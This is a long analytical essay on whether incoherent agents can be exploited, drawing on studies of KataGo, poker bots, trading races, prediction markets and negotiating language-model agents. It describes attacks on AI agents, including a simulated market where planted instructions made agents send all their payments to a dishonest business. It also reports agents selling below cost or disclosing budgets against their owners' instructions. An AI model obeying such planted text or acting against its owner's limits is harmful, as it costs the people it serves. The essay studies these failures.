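In chess, the method beat a version of AlphaZero trained for 50,000 steps but failed against one trained for 100,000 or more. The later version wasn't especially strong, since even with search it could beat only the lower settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Timbers and colleagues think the method failed because it won no early games and so had no wins to learn from. If so, the later version may still have exploitable flaws that a better-designed search would find.

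### Is a blunder incoherent?

KataGo was trained only to win, and a single aim can't form a circle like the taxi passenger's preferences. Like the agent in the rainy town who priced rain at 50 cents, it loses to its adversary on average because it makes an error that someone else can predict.

The error also counts as incoherence under a stricter standard, which requires a player to work out every consequence of the rules. Go involves no chance or hidden information, so the rules alone determine who would win from any position if both sides played perfectly. A player who met this standard would therefore never misjudge a loop. But every imperfect Go player, human or machine, is incoherent by this standard, and Yudkowsky said he did not expect advanced agents to meet it.

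Suppose KataGo sold tickets on its games, priced at its own estimates of who would win. At move nine of the game described above, a ticket paying $1 if the adversary won would have cost less than 10 cents. Anyone who knew about the loop attack could have bought such tickets for many games and collected on most of them. They could still have lost money on any one game, so this is not a Dutch book. The buyer would also have information that KataGo had failed to compute, and philosophers such as Gustafsson would not treat losses to such a buyer as proof of irrationality.

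The Go results are much better evidence about efficiency. In the years before the attack, people could not systematically predict and exploit any error KataGo made at full strength, even though it was making an exploitable one all along. Yudkowsky said he had not yet seen a case like this, in which people who can't name a flaw go wrong by reasoning as if there were none. The example covers only one game and a program that stayed fixed while its opponent trained. A system that adapted to its losses would have been harder to exploit.

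### Poker programs that lost more than a player who always folds

Poker programs showed the same gap between strength and exploitability. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested leading programs with local best response, which chooses each action as if nobody would bet again in that hand. The programs tested included the second- and third-place finishers in that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition. All of them were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

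A poker player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, giving up one big blind in one seat and half of one in the other. Lisý and Bowling found that some of the programs could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand, about four times as much. These programs simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical. Programs that kept the hands separate had to limit themselves to considering a few bet sizes, and an opponent could exploit that by betting other amounts.

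The programs did well in the competition because their rivals weren't designed to exploit them. Local best response also requires the probability that the program will take each action with every hand it might hold, whereas a person at the table sees only the bets and sometimes the cards. Here too, access to a copy of the program matters more than general skill at the game.

A program's resistance to one such test can also change quickly. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a poker program of the same name that recalculates its strategy as the hand develops. Local best response lost to it by more than 0.35 big blinds per hand under a variety of settings. The paper concludes that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses takes a search that looks further ahead.

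None of this makes the older programs incoherent, because their strategies might have been sensible against the opponents they were built to face. They lost because they faced a different opponent and had no way to detect the difference.

### Stock markets at a few millionths of a second

Arbital's model of efficiency is the stock market, where ordinary investors can't predict which prices are wrong. But some prices are wrong very briefly, and machines compete to profit from them. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for a moment. In what economists call latency arbitrage, the first trader to accept an old offer profits at the expense of whoever posted it.

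In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. They obtained the full record of messages between traders and the exchange, which includes failed attempts to trade. Ordinary market data omit those attempts, so they show who won a race but not whether anyone else competed.

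For each company in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed firms, Aquilina and colleagues counted an average of 537 trading races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about 200,000 millionths of a second just to react to a signal. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable judged by the price a second later. But races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and the researchers estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in them across the world's stock markets.

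The victims of this trading included fast firms as well as slow humans. Six firms won 82% of the races and did about 80% of the buying and selling at outdated prices, but they had posted only about 42% of the offers involved. Much of the money therefore came from other market participants, and ultimately from investors who paid more to trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%.

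A firm can win these races without reasoning better than its rivals, because the news is public and many firms see it at essentially the same time. Exchanges process orders one by one, so even if all the firms were equally fast, one would still come first and take the profit. An exchange that processed orders in frequent batches could end the races without making any trader more intelligent. How exploitable the slower traders are therefore depends partly on the exchange's rules.

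The traders who posted the outdated offers didn't necessarily have incoherent beliefs either. Their prices were reasonable when they posted them, but they couldn't withdraw the offers in time. The inconsistency is only between the two exchanges' prices, as it was between the probabilities of the two copies that had read different reports about a company.

### Fifteen cents for a Dutch book

Prediction markets offer actual Dutch books, though most are tiny. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 173 professional basketball games played in February and March 2026. Polymarket lets people bet on who will win and, in a separate market, on the margin. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the favourite wins, and another pays $1 if the underdog wins or loses by a single point. At least one ticket must pay, so if the pair costs 99 cents, a trader who buys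 both makes at least a cent.

Cheng and colleagues found 290 chances to make this kind of trade. Most came in the last minutes of a game, when one basket can change the odds sharply. Those that arose during play typically lasted 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%. In about three quarters of cases, the tickets on offer limited the trade to an average of 14.8 pairs, which would earn about 15 cents at that return. A person could in principle act within 16 seconds, but would have to watch many markets at once for a very small reward.

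Gaps within a single market, where the two sides of one bet cost less than $1 together, were much rarer. Cheng and colleagues found seven in more than 3,000 markets, and these typically lasted 3.6 seconds. Prices were recorded only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so the durations are rough and the study would have missed many shorter gaps. It also measured the profit available to traders rather than the profit they made.

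*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that traders made $1.12 million in profit from inconsistent prices in Polymarket events with several possible outcomes. About 97% of this came from strategies that used a facility for converting one set of tickets directly into another. Only $32,000 came from buying a complete set of tickets and waiting for the event to settle. The same inconsistent prices were therefore worth far more to someone who could convert tickets immediately.

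Machines have not removed every inconsistency. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the prices of equivalent bets on different platforms and finds gaps that persist for most of a market's life, with one platform consistently giving the event a higher probability than the other. Large gaps appear even in actively traded markets. To profit, a trader must first recognise that two differently worded questions are about the same event, and may then have to leave money tied up until the bets are settled. Speed doesn't help with either problem. A program can check a fixed rule about basketball margins thousands of times a second, but to match questions across platforms it has to interpret their wording. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to sort through possible matches on Polymarket alone, and traders with better models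 may be able to find gaps that today's fastest programs miss.

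## Can other AI systems exploit today's language-model agents?

Companies and researchers now build language-model agents that haggle, compare offers and pay without a person checking each step. When two such agents bargain, the stronger one tends to get the better price, and weaker ones sometimes accept deals that are worse than no deal. There is much less evidence that machines can find flaws in these agents that people would miss, because researchers have rarely tested whether people can exploit the same agents.

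### Training an opponent to bargain

The closest counterpart to the Go experiment is to train one language model to take money from another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, to buy everyday products as cheaply as possible from an untrained copy of itself. The buyer knew its budget, the seller knew its cost, and neither knew the other's limit. When the budget was above the cost, a deal earned the buyer this reward:

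reward = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

With a budget of $100, a cost of $50 and a price of $60, the reward was 40/50, or 0.8. A negotiation that ended without a deal earned nothing, and an offer above the budget earned −1.

The buyer soon learned to open very low, and sellers began to walk away. It then raised its opening offers, and sellers started making deals again. Later it opened low again, but argued for longer and kept the seller talking. With a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70, the untrained model paid its whole budget. The trained model opened at $10 and paid $30.

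The average rewards show how far this skill carried over to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that the buyer had never met in training:

| Buyer | Against the seller used in training | Against GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.77 | 0.41 |

KataGo's adversary rarely beat other Go programs, but this buyer did well against an unfamiliar and more capable seller. It seems to have learned to bargain in general, not just to handle one opponent. Its demands lost it some deals. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, it reached agreement 75% of the time, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer.

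The sellers got poor bargains, but they could never end up worse off than if they had refused to sell, because the software intercepted any message in which a seller went below its cost. Still, they could have avoided some of their concessions. When Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to be stubborn and refuse nearly all offers, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12. A seller that usually concedes to a bold opening offer is making an error that a buyer can predict, although one that never concedes will lose sales.

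Other attempts at this kind of training have produced smaller gains. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers of four sizes and tested each in the same 1,152 negotiations with two leading models it had not trained against. Training raised the smallest seller's score by 0.001 and the largest one's by 0.078. When they retrained the smallest seller at ten times the learning rate, it improved more, but mainly against the buyer from the same model family as its training opponents, which is closer to what happened in Go.

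*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that training a model on examples roughly doubled its share of the gains from trade but made it close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the rate of deals but lost some of the extra gains.

*Profit is the Red Team* (2026) turns this kind of training into a general test. An opponent plays repeated economic games against an agent and learns only from the profit it makes, so no judge has to decide whether a tactic counts as an attack. The four games include one in which the players split a fixed sum and an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Developers can use transcripts of the games to make the agent harder to exploit.

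The opponent's average profit gives a minimum estimate of the agent's exploitability, but it doesn't show what kind of loss the agent suffered. Suppose two players are splitting $100, and the agent could get $25 by walking away. Accepting $30 would be a poor bargain, but accepting $10 would leave it $15 worse off for certain. In the auction, an agent that bids $12 for something it values at $10 may lose $2 or nothing, but it can't gain. To classify a loss, researchers therefore need to know what the agent would have had without the deal.

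### What a weaker agent costs its owner

Some agents get better prices than others without any special training. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained with itself, the average price was about $1.42 million. When it bought from the older GPT-3.5, it paid an average of $1.22 million, or 14% less. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself.

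Property probably dominates the figures, since the averages are so high. The 14% is a fall in price, and the seller's profit could fall by much more. If the seller's cost was 80% of the usual price, its profit would fall from 20% of that price to 6%, a drop of 70%.

It isn't clear what makes an agent good at bargaining. Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of one Qwen model, and the larger ones got better deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar trend among Google's Gemini models but not across all the models it tested. Persuasive language seems to be only part of the explanation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared bargaining in ordinary language with bargaining through structured offers. With structured offers, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 51.4% to 45.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but five other models showed no detectable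 change.

Project Deal, a marketplace that Anthropic ran for its employees, shows whether people notice a weaker agent. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are sizeable compared with the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

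The employees then saw the results of all four markets, without knowing which model had represented them in each. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, they gave the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

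There is no sign that people noticed, but a survey of 28 people could have missed a modest tendency to prefer Opus. Respondents were also comparing collections of different goods, where a couple of dollars is easy to overlook.

Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively made no significant difference to the prices it got. This contrasts with the result for the stubborn seller in Liu and colleagues' experiment, though that seller's instructions were much more extreme. Agents did all the bargaining in Project Deal and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so neither shows whether a human negotiator would have beaten the weaker agents by as much.

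### Deals worse than no deal

In some of Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, agents did worse than get a poor price. They had told buyers never to exceed their budgets and sellers never to go below the wholesale cost, and to reject any deal that broke these limits. The agents sometimes accepted such deals anyway, as the percentages for six of the nine models show:

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
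|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

A seller that knows its cost and could refuse takes a guaranteed loss when it sells below cost. Exploiting it this way takes one trade, whereas a money pump takes several. Most models sold below cost more often when the buyer's budget was 20% below the wholesale price, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases. The seller gave in to a buyer with little money, so the buyer didn't need a clever strategy.

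These sales don't necessarily show that the model's own preferences were inconsistent. The model may have valued reaching an agreement, or pleasing the other side, more than its owner's profit. In that case the sales satisfied its preferences at the owner's expense. As with the twitching robot, we have to specify a resource before we can count a loss, and here the owner's instructions determine which resource counts.

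Some buyers also paid more than the listed retail price. Zhu and colleagues found in a sample of these conversations that the seller had often asked about the buyer's budget early on. The buyer disclosed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. This error is predictable, since anyone who knows about the habit can ask every such agent the same question, and a human salesperson would probably think to ask it too.

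Buyers were told to get the lowest possible price whatever their budget, but those with large budgets bargained less hard, even when they paid no more than the list price. The average discount was almost nine percentage points larger at the tightest budgets than at the most generous ones. A seller who could guess a buyer's budget would therefore know when to hold out for a higher price.

### False claims and fast replies

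Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested agents against dishonest sellers in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mostly by Microsoft researchers. The agents ordered food or hired contractors for imaginary customers. Some businesses' descriptions included false credentials, invented reviews or frightening claims about competitors. Others included text that posed as instructions to the customer's agent.

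GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several of these tactics. The fake instructions often made them send all their payments to the dishonest business. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and only slightly more on GPT-4.1. All of these models are now more than a year old.

The vulnerable agents were making a predictable error. A business that lies in its description can't be sure of winning any particular customer, but it will win more customers on average. The researchers designed the tactics without a machine to search for them, so people could exploit these agents unaided, and the agents were not efficient relative to people. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents that are much more highly optimised.

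Sonnet 4.5's resistance is harder to interpret because the model faced only a fixed list of tactics in the experiment, and nobody trained an opponent to look for others. A determined search might find tactics that work, as it did with Fluri and colleagues' chess engine.

An opponent could also exploit Sonnet 4.5 without lying, by being the first to send it a proposal. All the models chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o chose the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

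The habit doesn't hurt the customer if the proposals are equally good. But a business that always replied first could raise its prices and still win the order, until its offer was bad enough that the agent waited for another. A person who knew about this habit could predict the agent's choice, but an automated competitor could send a proposal before the person finished typing one. It would have this advantage even without better information, as automated traders do in the stock market.

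Most of the agents also did worse when they had more options. When a search returned a hundred businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. A business might profit from this by flooding the listings, though none in the experiment tried. The customers were imaginary, so the experiment couldn't show whether real people would notice that their agents had chosen badly.

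### Do language models have circular preferences?

We can't tell from most of these losses whether an agent's preferences form a cycle. To test for that, researchers usually ask a model to choose between every pair of items on a list, then count the sets of three in which its choices are cyclic.

Larger models have fewer of these cycles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found this in 23 models that chose between descriptions of possible outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave the choices consequences by showing 20 models pairs of questions and making each model answer the one it picked. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

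Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Leaving out the models with the strongest bias changed the correlation only to −0.60. But when Wang, Lobanova and colleagues used professional tasks instead of questions, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which is weak enough to be due to chance. They count position bias as itself a form of incoherence. An opponent can steer a model that has this bias just by controlling the order of the options.

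Other tests have found less coherence. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models about trade-offs that would affect the models themselves, such as restrictions on their capabilities or being shut down. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and topic showed what they considered meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model that doesn't respond to the size of the stakes doesn't necessarily have circular preferences, but its choices are hard to describe with a utility function.

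*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) gave ten Llama models choices between gambles. It found only a few failures of transitivity, all in versions that developers had tuned for conversation or following instructions. Tuning may therefore introduce inconsistencies as well as remove them, though a few cases are not much evidence.

### Cycles that come from several rankings

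A cycle might just be noise, since a model with one consistent ranking will produce a few cycles if it sometimes picks the wrong item. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this explanation on seven open-weight models. The models chose repeatedly between jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The researchers also changed the wording and reversed the order of the options to rule out those causes.

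A single ranking with random noise could not account for the results. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings, each consistent by itself, often predicted a model's choices better than any single ranking. They suggest that a model absorbs conflicting values from its many authors and trainers, and that different answers draw on different values.

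Alice, Bob and Carol's company board had circular preferences for the same reason. Two of the three directors prefer plan X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A model could answer each question as one of these directors, picked at random. A trader could then give the model plan Y and offer to replace it with X for a cent, then X with Z for another cent, and then Z with Y for a third. The model would accept each offer with a probability of two thirds, so each sale would take 1.5 attempts on average. After an average of 4.5 offers, the trader would have made 3 cents and the model would have plan Y again.

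The trader can also profit when a model's inconsistencies are only noise, so showing that they are noise would not show that they are harmless. Suppose a model has the single ranking X, Y, Z and picks the better plan two thirds of the time. It replaces Y with X, or Z with Y, after an average of 1.5 offers. Replacing X with Z takes an average of three, because the model accepts only by mistake. A full circle now takes six offers, but the trader still makes 3 cents.

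The scheme could fail if the model kept to one ranking for a whole conversation. If Bob answered every question, he would pay for X and then refuse to exchange it for Z. The trader would then have to make the offers in separate sessions, where the model might answer as somebody else. A model that could see its earlier trades might also notice that they formed a cycle and stop trading.

### Running the money pump

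Tests that only collect choices can show that a money pump is possible, but not that a loss occurred. According to Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that they could exploit language models directly, using Dutch books against inconsistent probabilities and money pumps against circular preferences. Both methods guarantee a loss in the strict sense.

These results don't show that the exploiter has to be a machine. Anyone who has found a cycle can turn it into a money pump with simple arithmetic. Finding the cycle takes longer. A list of 50 items, as in Chawla and colleagues' tests, has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three. A person could find a cycle in a short list by hand, but would want a program for a long one, though they could do the same work themselves given enough time.

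Andrews also describes a method that economists use to detect inconsistent shopping. Suppose an agent always prefers having more fruit, and prices alternate between two kinds of day:

| | Odd days | Even days |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a pear | $1 | $2 |
| What the agent buys | 3 apples, 1 pear | 1 apple, 3 pears |
| What it pays | $7 | $7 |
| Cost of its other basket | $5 | $5 |

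On odd days, the agent passes up the pear basket, although buying it would leave $2 for more fruit. On even days, it does the same with the apple basket. No consistent ranking of the baskets fits both choices. A trader could buy each basket on the day it costs $5, store it overnight, and sell it to the agent for $7 the next day, making $2 per basket.

Economists have indices that measure how much money someone could in principle extract from such choices. They also use a consistency score that is 1 when the choices fit some set of preferences (apart from a technical exception). Here the score is 5/7, or about 0.71, because the agent would have to treat its $7 budget as $5 for the contradiction to disappear.

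### Were people any better or worse as opponents?

For KataGo, the machine's success could be compared with a record of people's attempts. Researchers have not built a similar record for the language-model agents in these bargaining experiments. When a trained buyer gets a low price from one of these agents, it shows that a machine can do so, but a good human negotiator might have done just as well.

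A few studies include people for comparison, not as opponents. Andrews cites experiments by Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5 the same kind of budgeting tasks that economists give human subjects. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in all four areas they tested, higher than people score in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that these tasks involved only two goods and a limited number of budgets, so a larger set might have revealed more contradictions.

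GPT-3.5 was also one of the weakest bargainers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It sold for 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did, and it broke its limits in about 6% of cases as both buyer and seller. So a model can appear almost perfectly coherent in a preference test and still be easy to exploit in bargaining. The two experiments used quite different tasks, but any forecast that relied on the model's consistency score would have missed these losses.

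Better models may also keep some errors that people find easy to predict. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested language models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. As the models became more advanced, their answers about beliefs were often rational, but their answers about preferences became more like those of humans. Models can have such biases even if they have fewer preference cycles. The usual choices in the Allais paradox, for instance, conflict with expected utility theory without forming a cycle. People would have some advantage in exploiting these biases, since they have studied them in each other for decades.

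In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people, language models, and programs that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability played the same bargaining game. The programs pushed hard for their own gain and rejected many offers. People made concessions partly out of fairness. The language models made cautious proposals and accepted most offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that groups of people and groups of models earned similar totals, although the people asked for more and were refused more often. An agent that accepts most offers looks easy to exploit by bargaining hard, but these totals compare one group with another, so they don't show how much a person could win from a language model.

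## Can unusual situations expose incoherence without any opponent?

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources even when nobody is trying to take them. Omohundro's example of a driver going in circles involves no taxi fares, but the driver still wastes time and energy, and nobody gains what the driver loses. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe agents that don't maximise expected utility as exploitable "by other agents or by the environments".

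### A losing order of events

Suppose an AI system decides which of three ports a company ships through. It prefers port A to B, B to C, and C to A, and every move wastes $1,000 in haulage. The company starts at A. Over the year, space becomes available once at each port.

If space opens at C, then B, then A, the system moves each time and ends up back at A, $3,000 poorer. If space opens at B, then C, then A, the system turns down B, moves to C and stays there. Only one of the six possible orders causes the full $3,000 loss, so a random order has a one in six chance of causing it, but an opponent who controlled the openings could choose that order every time. If all three ports always had space, the system might have settled on one of them, and nobody would have learned that its preferences were circular.

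Omohundro describes a real bird whose surroundings led it to waste its effort. It took its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival male and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Omohundro blames a flaw in the bird's preferences, but a false belief would explain the first attack just as well, since a perfectly coherent bird might attack what it took to be a rival. The month of attacks is harder to explain that way, because the bird had plenty of evidence that they achieved nothing.

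### What selection repairs and what it leaves

Omohundro argues that if the bird's ancestors had lived among car bumpers, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. He concludes that evolution pushes animals towards rationality "only in the situations that actually occur", and says that studies of human irrationality likewise involve situations that were uncommon while humans were evolving. In a talk the following year, he extended the point to markets, where competitors put pressure only on the flaws they are currently exploiting.

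Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to be different, because it could examine its own structure and remove weaknesses before anyone exploited them. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) concludes that self-improvement makes systems converge on the rational agent of John von Neumann's work in economics. In the later talk, he adds the condition that removing a flaw must not be too burdensome. He also expects such a system to modify itself cautiously, because a change that subtly altered its goals would make all its future behaviour worse by its present standards.

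Training works more like evolution than like this kind of self-inspection. It scores what a system does in the situations it meets and adjusts the system to score better. We can expect the system to behave roughly coherently in a new situation that closely resembles those, since training has already penalised wasteful behaviour in similar ones. But training doesn't correct waste that occurs only in situations it never presents, so we have less reason to expect coherence the further a situation is from those in training.

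Training on a wide enough range of situations might teach a system to calculate expected utility explicitly, even in situations it had never seen. It would then behave coherently there, but people might have little idea what it was maximising, because training would have shaped its goals only for familiar situations.

A self-improving system would also have to find its flaws before it could repair them. It would have to think of the situations that trigger them, and there are far more situations than it could check. KataGo played a vast number of games against itself without discovering that it misjudged looped groups, although nobody had designed it to look for its own weaknesses.

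Armstrong and colleagues doubt that an AI would necessarily try very hard to avoid small losses. An agent that already maximised expected utility would want to eliminate every avoidable loss, however small, but one that doesn't yet do so has no reason to want this and may put up with small losses indefinitely. If it has a limited understanding of itself, it might also decide that adopting a utility function is too dangerous, because it could permanently lose something it values.

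They offer people as evidence, since people can reflect on their own irrationality, yet many make little effort to reduce it. A commenter replied that this is often sensible, because learning takes time, people have short working lives, and giving up some rationality for pleasure is reasonable for someone who wants pleasure. An AI with a longer life and easier ways to learn would have more to gain from repairing itself. How much more it would gain depends partly on how often it will encounter the situations that trigger its flaws.

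### One situation in a million

Suppose one case in a million triggers a particular flaw. The probability of meeting such a case at least once in 10,000 independent cases is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 1%, so developers who tested the system on 10,000 ordinary cases would have about a 99% chance of missing the flaw. If many copies of the system then handled a billion cases between them, they would meet the triggering case about 1,000 times.

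If developers see no failures in 10,000 tests, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A rate that high would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion encounters. Developers would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million flaw at least once.

They might reasonably decide not to fix the flaw. If each failure costs $100, the flaw costs $100,000 over a billion encounters, or a hundredth of a cent per encounter. Leaving it in place is cheaper unless they can find and fix it for less than $100,000. This reasoning assumes the encounters are independent, but they may not be. If the trigger is an event such as a stock exchange closing without warning, the copies may go for years without a failure and then all fail on the same afternoon, which makes the losses harder to absorb.

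An opponent can make a rare situation common. Suppose the flaw appears only when twenty yes-or-no features of a situation all have the right values. If each feature is independent and equally likely to go either way, this happens by chance about once in a million times (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). An opponent who can set all twenty features needs a very different number of attempts depending on what he knows and sees:

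- If he knows the right combination, he needs one attempt.
- If he sees how close he is, for instance because the agent's prices get slightly worse with each correct feature, he can change one feature at a time and keep the changes that help. He needs at most 21 attempts.
- If he sees only whether the flaw has appeared, he has to try one combination after another, and will need about half a million attempts on average.

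Fluri and colleagues' genetic algorithm relied on this kind of partial feedback to find inconsistencies in a chess engine. Without such feedback, control over the situation helps an opponent much less. An opponent who needs half a million attempts would probably need a copy of the agent to practise on.

### Predictable errors and erratic ones

The flaw discussed so far produces the same error whenever its trigger appears. An agent might instead behave differently each time it meets the same situation. An opponent would then find it harder to plan how to exploit the error, but the agent could lose just as much.

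Suppose an agent orders stock for a shop that needs 100 boxes. We can measure its error as the average squared difference between what it orders and what the shop needs. This splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average order and 100. Variance is the average squared difference between each order and the agent's own average. In the table, an agent that orders one of two amounts is equally likely to order either.

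| Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 80 or 120 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 110 or 130 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 99 or 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The agent that always orders 120 boxes and the one that orders either 80 or 120 are both off by 20 boxes each time. A wholesaler who knows that the first agent always over-orders can buy its surplus cheaply every week. He can't count on a surplus from the erratic agent, which orders too little half the time and leaves the shop with empty shelves. The erratic agent's owner still loses money from these errors, even if nobody exploits them.

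### Do models become more erratic on longer tasks?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) made this split for language models. It builds on the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023. According to the theory, more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, in the sense that no single goal describes what they do. Sohl-Dickstein had asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent. These rankings record people's impressions, and a more intelligent entity may look less coherent partly because its reasons are harder to follow.

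The 2026 experiments used repeated attempts at the same task, usually at least 30, instead of impressions. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers of boxes. Two alternative versions gave similar results.

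"Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It doesn't measure whether beliefs and preferences fit together. A taxi passenger who paid for the same three pointless rides every time would have an error-incoherence of zero.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, and with the number of actions it took when repairing software. Difficulty alone might have explained this, since harder tasks tend to take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same task. Both groups had similar success rates, but the longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence.

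They suggest that random errors accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them. This can't fully explain why variance makes up a larger share of the error in longer series, because consistent errors accumulate too. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1 and a constant drift of 0.1. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is 0.01n². Variance makes up 91% of the error after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and only 9% after 1,000. The models may also be correcting their consistent errors along the way, or a small early difference may send two attempts in quite different directions.

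Instructing a model to reason for longer had a different effect from reasoning that happened to run long. Larger reasoning budgets improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is probably because larger budgets let models go back and correct mistakes.

Averaging several attempts helped more reliably. With o4-mini on a set of difficult science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. If the agent that orders 110 or 130 boxes averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 100 to 25, and variance would make up about 6% of its error instead of 20%. It would still order 20 boxes too many on average. The agent would have to average its attempts before placing an order, since agents usually can't undo an action and try again.

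### Does greater capability help?

The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and variance made up a smaller share of those errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, variance's share stayed the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Any rise came from bias falling faster than variance, not from larger models getting worse at the hard questions.

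The same thing happened more clearly in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each model continue from its own previous steps, so a small mistake could take it to a point the optimiser would not have reached, where the next step might be harder to judge. Variance made up a larger share of the error with every step. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

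They expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The exception is when developers reward the wrong thing in training. A more capable model will then produce the wrong result more reliably, so most of its error will be bias, which an opponent could predict.

### What the critics objected to

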